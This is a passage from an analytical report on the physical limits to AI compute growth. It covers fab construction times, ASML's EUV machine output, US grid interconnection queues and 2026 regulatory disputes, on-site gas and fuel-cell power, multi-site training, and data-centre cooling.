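Output from a new process is low at first, while engineers find and adjust the steps that ruin chips. TSMC's 2 nm process went into high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025, but it brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC expects to more than double its yearly 2 nm capacity in 2027, according to 张.

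### Construction times

*No Permits No Fabs*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, covers about 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. The construction company Exyte gives more recent figures for large fabs, and its figures also include permits and design.

| Region | CSET: start of construction to production | Exyte: permits and design to first wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | – |
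| South Korea | 620 days | – |
| Taiwan | 654 days | 19–20 months |
| Europe | 690 days (with the Middle East) | 34 months |
| China | 701 days | – |
| United States | 736 days | 38 months |
| World average | 682 days | – |

American fabs take twice as long to build as Taiwanese ones in Exyte's figures, but took only 13% longer in CSET's data, which Tom's Hardware summarises. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the longer American build times to slow permits and to builders not working around the clock. CSET counts from the start of construction, so its figures leave out most of the wait for permits. Its averages also include many older fabs, which were smaller and simpler than today's leading-edge fabs.

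Individual plants vary widely in how long they take to build and bring into production. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, took 20 months to build, according to the Daily Tribune, but it makes older types of chip. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024, more than three years later. SK hynix started work on its M15X memory fab in South Korea in spring 2024 and expected full output by the end of 2026, a little over two and a half years later.

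### EUV machines

A company with enough money and the necessary approvals can build several fabs at once, but it can't equip them for leading-edge production unless ASML supplies the EUV machines. According to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*, every process below 7 nm depends on these machines, and makers of advanced memory increasingly use them too.

An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin, about 50,000 times a second. The hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, short enough to print very fine lines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask, which holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, and project a smaller copy of the pattern onto the wafer. The machine repeats this until it has covered the whole wafer.

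ASML built 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In July, ASML (2026) planned to build about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, or about 85. It was also looking into another 30% increase for 2028, which would bring that year's output to about 110. By October, it considered those numbers too low to meet demand and was studying a larger increase for 2028. Some customers wanted to place orders for 2030.

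Part of the extra output comes from using existing time and space better. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is shortening its tests and converting research clean-room space to production. The company can make these changes quickly, but only once.

Further growth depends on suppliers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company was working closely with Zeiss, the German firm that makes the mirrors, according to a news report on SemiWiki. Zeiss must polish and measure each mirror until it is smooth to a fraction of a nanometre. Another German company, Trumpf, builds the lasers for the light source. Both suppliers need specialised equipment and people with rare skills to increase output. ASML is the only buyer of these parts, so a supplier that expands too far cannot sell the surplus elsewhere.

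### How many machines a gigawatt needs

The previous section's estimate of 17,000 logic wafers for a gigawatt of B200s covers only the AI chips. Adding half as many again for other processors and networking chips brings the total to about 25,000. The same gigawatt needs 67 million GB of memory. A B200's memory dies measure about 120 mm², so roughly 500 fit on a wafer, and each die holds 3 GB. If two thirds of the dies end up in working stacks, each wafer provides 1,000 GB, and the gigawatt needs 67,000 memory wafers.

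Chipmakers don't publish how many EUV exposures a wafer goes through. Assuming 20 for a 3 nm logic wafer and 5 for a memory wafer:

exposures = 25,000 × 20 + 67,000 × 5 ≈ 840,000

ASML rates its current machine at 230 wafers an hour. Real output is much lower because many layers need more light than the rating assumes, and machines stop for maintenance or wait for wafers. At a third of the rated speed, a machine makes about 670,000 exposures a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips each year would take about 1.3 machines.

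This figure is rough. Chips with 288 GB of memory instead of 192 GB would raise it to 1.5, and slower machines or more exposures per wafer could push it to 3. The table shows how many gigawatts of chips ASML's new machines could print per year if chipmakers used all of them for AI.

| | Machines built that year | Total since the start of 2026 | Yearly output at 1.3 machines per GW | Yearly output at 3 machines per GW |
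|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 65 | 50 GW | 22 GW |
| 2027 | 85 | 150 | 115 GW | 50 GW |
| 2028 | 110 | 260 | 200 GW | 87 GW |

A machine keeps printing for many years, so yearly output depends on the running total of machines. Machines also take time to install and ramp up, so the 2028 row shows what the industry could print in 2029 or 2030. If half of the new machines went to AI, they would add about 45 to 100 GW of chips a year by then, on top of what older machines print.

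That limit is high compared with 2025 production. The industry added 13 million H100e that year, equivalent to about 15 GW of B200s, which would take 20 to 45 EUV machines to make. EUV capacity did not limit the supply of AI chips then.

Chip fabrication could become the limit because the supply of chipmaking machines grows slowly. Going from 44 machines in 2025 to 110 in 2028 would mean growth of about 36% a year, while the world's AI computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold. AI companies can outgrow the supply of machines for a while by taking wafers from phone and PC makers and by getting more computing out of each wafer. Once they have taken most of the wafers, their growth depends on new machines and better chips.

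Higher bids for EUV machines would help little in the short run, because ASML would need years to expand. ASML's third-quarter sales work out to about $270 million per standard EUV machine, so the 1.3 machines needed to print a gigawatt of chips every year would cost about $350 million. That is around a third of the cost of memory for a single gigawatt, and AI companies could easily justify paying several times as much for the machines.

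#### Getting more from each machine

ASML's next standard model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one. The company also sells upgrades that raise the output of installed machines. These upgrades don't require a new building and arrive much sooner than a new machine.

Newer High-NA EUV machines collect light over a wider angle and print finer lines. Intel has found that one High-NA exposure can replace three standard ones on some layers. High-NA machines cover half the area per exposure, though, so a large AI die needs two exposures that join precisely. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a target of 160 wafers an hour for joined exposures on a future model. A standard machine making three passes at 230 wafers an hour would finish about 77 an hour, so the new model would roughly double the output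 for those layers.

High-NA lithography machines will do little to increase production of AI logic chips before the end of the decade, because TSMC plans to adopt them only in 2030 or 2031, once they are more mature and cheaper to run. Samsung plans to use them for memory from 2028, which could help memory production sooner.

### Why chipmakers expand cautiously

In July TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in Arizona, which Wei said would pay for perhaps four or more fabs, including packaging plants. That is up to $25 billion each. The owner spends most of the money before a fab earns any revenue, and can't easily use the building or machines for another purpose.

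McKinsey estimates that equipment makes up about 35% of the cost of production over a fab's lifetime and construction another 10–15%. Nearly half of the cost is therefore fixed, however many wafers the fab makes. If the fab runs half empty, the fixed cost per wafer doubles and the total cost per wafer rises by nearly 50%. TSMC's gross margin of about 66% would absorb this at current prices, but prices also fall in a glut. Two memory makers, Germany's Qimonda and Japan's Elpida, became insolvent in 2009 and filed for bankruptcy in 2012 respectively, both after memory prices collapsed.

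When an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, about AI demand in January 2026, he said he was "also very nervous about it", according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC was then planning to spend $52–56 billion that year. By July Wei was more confident and expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he couldn't rule out a dip before then.

TSMC also discounts its customers' forecasts. Wei said he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If two cloud companies both expect to win the same business, each will ask for enough chips to serve it, but only one will need them. To guard against this, TSMC sends its own staff to check whether customers' data centres are being built on time and will have power. By October the staff had reported good progress.

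#### TSMC's spending in 2026

TSMC raised its 2026 budget for buildings and equipment to $60–64 billion in July, and Focus Taiwan reports that it kept this figure in October even as it raised its sales forecast. This is a large increase, since the company spent $101 billion over the previous three years combined, but sales are also growing quickly. If TSMC meets its forecast for the last quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about $176 billion, and capital spending will be around 35% of that. The company said in April that it expected revenue to keep growing faster than capital spending.

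In July Wei said the gap between supply and demand was very big and that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. He welcomed Intel's rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more logic wafers.

It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from caution and how much from the time it takes to build. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October it described the supply of equipment as tight. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of the year. To meet its budget, it would need to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, more than in any earlier quarter, so part of a larger budget might have gone unspent.

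Low prices may add to the shortage. Wei joked that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said customers couldn't survive that. TSMC also says it doesn't favour any customer when capacity is short. This policy protects phone makers from being outbid by richer AI companies, but it also reduces TSMC's profit from each extra fab.

Epoch AI argues that this kind of caution will slow the growth of compute. Investors prefer to check the returns on each expansion before committing to the next. Larger expansions need new power plants and fabs, so each check takes longer. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035, though it thinks the effect could be half as large. TSMC's decision to start many fabs before seeing the returns on current AI spending suggests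 that companies don't always wait, at least while demand is this strong.

Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said that chipmakers would be affected quickly if their biggest buyers slowed spending, whether because of funding costs or because AI laboratories were pacing their work (The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026)). If chipmakers then cancelled new fabs, chip supply would be lower for years after AI companies started buying again.

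### Factories built, begun and announced

TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026. It plans 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six more abroad. The table shows its 3 nm fabs, which matter most for current AI chips, and its further plans in the United States.

| TSMC project | Status in October 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
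| New 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan | On schedule | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab (3 nm) | Built, installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another 3 nm fab in Tainan | Newly announced | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Japan (3 nm) | On track | 2028 |
| Further Arizona fabs for $100 billion | Announced | No fixed schedule |
| Texas | Assessing sites | None |

The second new fab in Tainan is due to start production 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it, much sooner than under Wei's usual timetable. TSMC had probably prepared the site already. Building next to existing fabs can be quicker than building in a new region, where early dates often slip. TrendForce reported delays at all three big American projects then under way. TSMC's first Arizona fab slipped by a year, Samsung's in Texas to 2025, and Intel's in Ohio from 2025 to the end of 2026. In 2025 Intel postponed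 the Ohio fab again, to 2030 or 2031.

Intel has leading-edge production in Arizona and plans to introduce its next process, 14A, in 2028. Tesla has signed a deal for Samsung to make some of its chips. Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese start-up, produced its first 2 nm test transistors on a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims for mass production in 2027. High yields on large AI dies are much harder to achieve than working transistors, and Rapidus has never run a fab at volume.

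Elon Musk's Terafab project is at an earlier stage. When he announced it, Wei replied that there were "no shortcuts" to building a fab and ramping it up. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity if TSMC ran the factory. If Musk's companies paid for the building, they would bear much of the risk of a glut, and TSMC could expand with less of its own money. But Terafab would need EUV machines, and ASML had nearly sold out for 2027 by July.

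## Supplying electricity to AI data centres

In the United States, getting power to a data centre usually takes longer than building it. Rabobank estimates that a grid connection takes 36 to 84 months and construction takes 12 to 24 months. A developer who applied for power and started construction on the same day could therefore have a finished building without electricity for one to six years.

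### From generator to chip

Many developers want new supply from natural gas, because a gas plant can run at any hour. The largest gas turbines produce about 400 MW each, so three could run a 1 GW site. Manufacturers have sold out of turbines until after 2030, according to Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, and a new power station can easily take more than five years. A managing director at the investment firm Carlyle put the price of a gas plant at more than $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*.

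High-voltage lines carry the power across the country. For the same power, doubling the voltage halves the current, and because the energy lost as heat grows with the square of the current, the loss falls to a quarter. The highest-capacity US lines run at 765,000 volts, and a corridor with two circuits carries 6–7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. Some direct-current lines in China, India and the EU carry more than 10 GW. A new line crosses many owners' land and needs permits along the whole route. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the wait for new grid infrastructure at up to a decade.

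The developer also needs permission to draw the power. Epoch AI reports that requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait can reach seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some places could readily supply one site with 1 GW, but 5 GW would "take some work".

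At the edge of the site, transformers in a substation lower the voltage again. A large one handles a few hundred megawatts, so a 1 GW site needs several. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that transformers used to take 24 to 30 months to be delivered and now take four or five years. Data centres compete for transformers with utilities that need to replace old equipment. In the United States, 55% of the smaller transformers that serve local networks are more than 33 years old, according to *Powering AI* (Webster and Willey, 2026).

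Most data centres also have batteries that take over the instant the grid fails, and generators that start soon afterwards. SemiAnalysis measured the average availability of the US grid at about 99.93%, which leaves about six hours a year without power. Microsoft decided its AI chips in Atlanta could do without backup generators and batteries because the local grid is unusually reliable. Developers who leave out this backup have less equipment to wait for.

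Inside the building, power supplies in each rack convert the electricity to the low voltages that chips use. A chip that draws 1,200 watts at about one volt takes more than a thousand amps. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 132 kilowatts, as much as roughly 100 American homes. Installing racks takes weeks or months. If the building is ready, the usual delay is getting the chips.

### How many chips a gigawatt can run

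Suppose a site can draw 1 GW and has a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, so that cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the power:

power for equipment = 1,000 MW / 1.2 ≈ 833 MW

power per chip, with its share of the rack = 132 kW / 72 ≈ 1.83 kW

chips = 833,000 kW / 1.83 kW ≈ 455,000

That is about 1.1 million H100e, which is probably too high because the calculation leaves out equipment outside the racks, such as storage and the network between racks. Epoch AI allows for more overhead and estimates that 10 GW could run about 3.7 million of the same chips, or 370,000 per gigawatt. The factor of 2.5 used earlier for total site power gives 333,000 per gigawatt. With that factor, the AI chips use 40% of the site's power, as in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, compared with 55% in the calculation that gave 1.1 million H100e.

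### Why grid queues are so long

A developer who wants to connect a large site files a request with the utility or grid operator. Engineers there simulate the grid at its busiest hours, with the new site added and an important line or power station out of service. If something would overload, they work out which upgrades the grid needs and what they would cost. Requests affect each other because one site can use up spare capacity that another was relying on. When a project drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it in the queue.

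Projects often drop out. In late July 2026, large customers had asked for 474 GW from the main Texas grid, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). That is more than five times the state's record demand. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests, or roughly 430 GW, which is 14 times what all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Chipmakers could not make nearly enough chips to use that much power, since all the high-bandwidth memory made in 2025 was enough for only about 35 GW of B200s.

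The queue grew this long because applying was cheap. Holbrook and colleagues say that a developer could once prepare a gigawatt-scale site for a few million dollars at most and sell it for a quick profit. A company that needs one site can also apply in five places and build wherever it gets approval first, which puts five times its real demand in the queues. As waits lengthen, developers have more reason to apply early and in more places.

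Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the Public Utility Commission of Texas, has said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and disclose any duplicate requests in the state.

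ERCOT, which runs the grid, then chose the first group of projects to study, called Batch Zero. In its preliminary count, it included 362 projects with a combined demand of 191.8 GW and excluded 373 with a combined demand of more than 300 GW, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). The included projects' demand was still about twice the state's record.

### New rules and disputes in 2026

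In August 2026 the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue and paused new connections for large ones. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT delayed Batch Zero as a result. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). That order also affected developers who planned to avoid the grid, because a gas plant needs an air permit.

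The environmental regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. The grid audit took longer, and in early December ERCOT planned to finish it by the 10th and present it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT must also check that Batch Zero projects are ready to build before studying how much power each can have.

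A pause of a few months adds little to a wait of several years. Uncertainty could do more damage, because lenders want to know when a site will have power. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium of her own.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators in June to show that their rules could handle very large customers or propose better rules. It asked for clearer studies, protection for other customers' bills, and options for sites that can cut their electricity use on request. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. But *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that one commissioner, David LaCerte, said the commission would dictate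 solutions if the operators failed to act. All six had responded by December. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that their proposals use similar tools but differ on who pays, who loses power first and whether a site must bring its own supply.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwest states and Washington, DC, expects peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres. It has proposed studying new sites and new power stations together in one 12-month process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. PJM says this should be twice as fast as the current process. But it expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first applicants would get their results around the end of 2028 and would then have to wait for any upgrades.

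PJM also wanted to be able to cut off large customers first in a shortage if they had not brought new generation. In October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The states will have to decide which customers lose power first. FERC did let PJM keep a register of large customers (FOX 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*).

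Another dispute is about who pays for new power stations. PJM failed to buy enough capacity in its last two main auctions, so it planned an emergency purchase of 6.8 GW, due to begin on 30 September. It put the purchase on hold when FERC objected that households and other existing customers might pay for data centres' demand. PJM planned to propose a fairer split of the costs by the end of October, according to *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026).

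### Generating power on site

Many developers now generate their own electricity on site. Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count 75 GW of firm orders for generating equipment at these AI sites, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. Only about 3 GW of US computing capacity will run on such equipment by the end of 2026. SemiAnalysis sells its data to the industry, and outsiders can't check the count, but some very large projects have clearly moved fast. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre that planned to generate more than 1 GW off the grid. By September 2026 OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing equipment and no grid supply.

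That campus uses more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, or at least 2.1 GW in total. With a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the site needs about 1.7 GW, and the other 0.4 GW covers for engines that are out for repair. Millions of grid customers can share the same spare power stations, but an off-grid site has to buy its own, which is one reason on-site plants are expensive. Holbrook and colleagues put the typical cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

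#### Turbines and engines

Large turbines use fuel efficiently, but utilities also want them, so there is a queue. A company that needs a turbine sooner can buy another customer's place. In one such deal, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% above it once all costs were included.

Gas engines are smaller, from 0.5 to about 20 MW, and utilities buy fewer of them. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data-centre orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level.

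Permits often cause the longest delays. A new gas plant goes through a full federal review, which can add years, if it could emit more than 250 US tons of a pollutant a year when running non-stop. For nitrogen oxides, at a controlled rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 250 MW plant comes close:

250,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.10 g ≈ 219 tonnes ≈ 241 US tons

A 1 GW plant would emit nearly four times the limit. Some developers choose a more lenient state. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and its power plant is in Mississippi. That state let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, and opponents are challenging the exemption in federal court.

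Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in New Mexico, has faced repeated obstacles in securing electricity. In November 2025 its developers applied for two separate gas plants, each with an emissions cap just below the limit. State officials said caps that close could not be enforced in practice, so the developers lowered them slightly. The public submitted more than 7,000 comments. In April 2026 the developers switched from turbines to fuel cells, and in August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceedings. The gas pipeline was due that month but did not yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in spring 2027 and the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the first application.

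A plant needs about 200 million cubic feet of gas a day per gigawatt, based on a contract at another Texas campus for 150 million a day, which is enough for about 750 MW of engines. A nearby pipeline is of little use if other customers have already reserved its capacity.

#### Fuel cells and batteries

A fuel cell makes electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so it produces far less nitrogen oxide. Project Jupiter's switch to fuel cells cut its expected emissions by about 92%. Permits can also come much faster. Texas approved one proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in less than four weeks, though Holbrook and colleagues warn that such a permit doesn't show that a project has a customer, money or gas.

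AI training causes another problem for any power plant that isn't connected to a grid. The chips calculate at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, so their power demand rises and falls sharply. At Colossus 1 it swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, so xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to smooth the load. Fuel cells also need storage because their output changes slowly. Project Jupiter could need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which store and release energy very quickly, while the largest existing supercapacitor installation has 58 MW.

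Batteries can't replace a power station because they only store energy. A small data centre in Sparks, Nevada, runs on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. A 1 GW site that ran on batteries for 14 hours a night would need 14,000 MWh, more than 200 times the capacity at Sparks. It would also need enough solar panels to run by day while charging the batteries.

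### Cutting load at peak hours

Utilities build a grid for its busiest hours, so much of its capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A data centre that cuts its demand during those hours can use the spare capacity without raising the peak. Mother Jones (2025) reports a calculation by Duke University researchers that the US grid could supply nearly 100 GW more if new customers cut their annual use by 0.5%, with cuts lasting less than three hours at a time on average. Epoch AI cites a lower figure from the same research, 76 GW for 22 hours of cuts a year, or about 0.25% of the time.

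This is a small sacrifice compared with the outages that data centres already plan for:

| Arrangement | Full power available | Equivalent hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Atlanta site, as designed | 99.99% | 1 |
| Average US grid | 99.93% | 6 |
| Flexible connection (76 GW of new demand) | 99.75% | 22 |
| Flexible connection (nearly 100 GW) | 99.5% | 44 |
| Solar and battery site in Nevada, first seven months | 99.2% | 70 |

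If a flexible connection let a site open one month earlier, the site would gain about 730 hours of operation. At 22 hours a year, cuts in supply would take 33 years to offset that gain.

Spare capacity across a region doesn't guarantee that the lines to a particular site can carry more power. The regional total also counts old power stations that run only a few hours a year, and running them much more would use more fuel and, in some places, require new permits. An advisory board to the US energy secretary concluded that flexible demand would help but would not remove the need for reliable new supply, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

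### Spreading one workload over many sites

A company that can't get several gigawatts in one place may still find a few hundred megawatts at each of many sites. Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run to test how far this approach could go. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 km of optical fibre, each near a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

The sites could split each training step's batch of text between them, but they would have to combine their results before starting the next step, which depends on those results. Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters and batches of 1.1 billion tokens. To finish in 100 days, the run would have to complete a batch about every 4.8 seconds.

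Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the results takes longer. At 16 bits for each parameter, over a link that carries 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second:

time to combine ≈ 0.024 + (72 × 10¹² × 16) / (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.22 seconds

That is less than 5% of the time for each batch, so the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The link would carry 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings. The plan would fail without dedicated links, because in one second an ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could send the results for a model of only about 560 million parameters.

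Companies have done this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Nobody has shown that it works with 23 sites, and the batch size is extrapolated from much smaller models. If the best batch size were a tenth as large, the sites would have to combine their results every half second, and the same network would slow training by up to 45%.

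Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses for as long as they can get the power. Splitting a training run over many sites adds links that can fail and would require permits in many states. Still, because runs can be split this way, a lack of multi-gigawatt sites probably would not stop very large training runs.

### What automated research can move or pause

Most automated research is easier to spread across sites than a training run, because each request to the model is independent and the text an agent reads and writes uses very little bandwidth. A 4,800 km detour adds 24 milliseconds to a proposal that takes about seven minutes to write. A 5 MW site could run about 9,000 agents, based on the earlier estimates of about 300 agents and 158 kilowatts per rack, including cooling.

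Evolutionary search is just as easy to move between sites when its tests are short. The central database can send a program to any site with a free chip and get back a score. If the score is a running time, though, every site needs the same type of chip for the results to be comparable. A site that pauses loses only the tests it was running.

Larger experiments are harder to find sites for. The 10²⁴ FLOP experiment described earlier, which occupies 100,000 H100s for nearly five hours, would draw about 175 MW. A 17.5 MW site with a tenth of the chips could run it in about two days. A company with ten such sites could run ten of these experiments at once and finish as many per week as a single 175 MW site. But each experiment would take ten times as long, so a search that needs 15 successive rounds would take a month instead of three days.

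A frontier training run is the hardest workload to move. It can save its parameters regularly and pause when the grid is short of power, but all its chips have to stop together. But part of the work is becoming easier to divide, because models in reinforcement learning spend much of their time generating attempts at problems, which separate sites can do with little communication.

Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference each used about a third of AI's power. Agents run on inference, and most experiments are small, so well over a third of the load could move between sites. A company short of power at its main campus could reserve it for large training runs and run its agents and small experiments elsewhere.

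### Power needs in 2030

Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs will draw between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. When they made the forecast, the largest runs drew just over 100 MW. They divided the growth in training compute by the growth in chips' energy efficiency and in the length of training runs:

growth in power ≈ 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8 times a year

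Epoch AI and EPRI used a range for each input, which gave growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. The forecast assumes that companies will respond to limits on the length of a run by building bigger clusters, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead, which would lower the figure. Epoch AI and EPRI also did not work out in detail whether anyone could supply so much power.

Recent construction is consistent with the forecast. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continues from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW, and cooling adds a fifth, the largest site will pass 4 GW in 2028 and 16 GW around the end of 2029. Supplying 16 GW to one place would take two or three of the largest transmission corridors in the United States. Generating it with gas engines would take about 3.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, as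 much as three 36-inch pipelines like a new one in Louisiana can carry. Reaching the top of the range therefore seems much more likely with several sites than with one.

AI data centres will together need much more power than any single training run. Epoch AI and EPRI consider more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide plausible by 2030, with more than 50 GW in the United States. Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Rabobank expects all US data centres to use about 300 TWh a year more by 2030, an average of about 34 GW. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to more than double by the end of the decade, according to Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*.

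Supplying enough electricity could become much harder in the 2030s. In *AI is going to run out of power*, Horton (2026) points out that if US AI data centres grew from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030, and continued at the same rate, they would reach 500 GW by 2035. Running non-stop, they would use about 4,400 TWh a year, more than the whole country used in 2021. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, argues that companies would need to start investing much more now. Chipmakers would also have to sustain this growth for ten years, so the projection is better read as a warning about lead times than as a forecast.

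### Whether money can buy power sooner

CSIS argues that electricity matters even more to developers than the supply of high-end chips, because the largest cloud companies can't get enough power for the chips they already own. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity but has trouble delivering it where data centres need it. Both views suggest that the problem is how long it takes to get power, and AI companies can pay a great deal to get it sooner.

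Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 1 GW of AI equipment can earn $100 billion a year from customers, so a $5 billion power plant would pay for itself in 20 days. But the same revenue also has to cover the rest of the site, which would cost about $19 billion for racks and $10 billion for buildings at Epoch AI's prices. On-site power would add about $4 billion, or 14%, to that total. Even if revenue were a tenth of Holbrook and colleagues' figure, a year's delay would cost $10 billion in sales per gigawatt, twice the price of the $5 billion plant. An AI company should therefore be willing to pay far more for electricity than almost any other customer.

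High bids help only if suppliers can produce more. Paying extra for a place in the turbine queue gets one buyer a turbine sooner but leaves another waiting. Engine makers can expand, but not especially fast. INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. That is 23% growth a year, slower than ASML plans for EUV machines. The supply for AI can grow faster than that because many companies make engines, and they can sell a larger share of them to data centres.

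Permits, pipelines and skilled workers are harder to obtain. SemiAnalysis estimates that US data-centre construction will be short 288,000 workers in 2027. Electricians are the largest group of workers on these sites. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, but SemiAnalysis rejects this claim.

Companies that spent heavily on power have so far got it fastest where the rules were loose. xAI rented gas generators that could be trucked to Memphis, and Mississippi let xAI run turbines before they had a permit. Project Jupiter also had a wealthy customer, but its developers will probably have to wait until 2028 for full power. A company that pays for on-site generation can avoid the longest grid queues, but it should still expect to wait one to three years for a gigawatt.

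## Removing heat from AI data centres

A data centre that draws 1 GW must remove nearly 1 GW of heat, because its chips do no mechanical work and store almost no energy. If the cooling system removes heat more slowly than the chips produce it, they warm up until they slow down, shut off or break.

### From transistor to outside air

The heat starts in the transistors and the wiring between them. A B200 releases 1,200 watts from about 16 cm² of silicon, or 75 watts per cm², roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. The heat passes through the silicon and a thin conducting layer into a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels that carry liquid. The chip's temperature is then:

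chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

If the thermal resistance between chip and coolant is 0.03 °C per watt, a B200 runs 36 °C hotter than its coolant. A gap in the conducting layer, or dirt or corrosion in the channels, raises this resistance. Hotter transistors leak more current, which produces more heat.

Pumps carry the warm coolant to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to a second loop that serves the whole building. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the outdoor equipment out of the narrow channels. If a pump failure stops the flow through a 130 kW rack that holds 50 kg of water, the water warms by about 0.6 °C per second, so the chips have perhaps half a minute before they must slow down or shut off.

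The building's loop carries the heat outdoors. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over pipes containing the liquid and works only while the air is cooler than the liquid. A cooling tower evaporates water, which can cool the liquid below the air temperature. A chiller works like a large refrigerator and can cool the liquid in any weather, but it uses much more electricity.

### Why dense racks need liquid

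The flow a rack needs follows from one equation:

heat removed = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise

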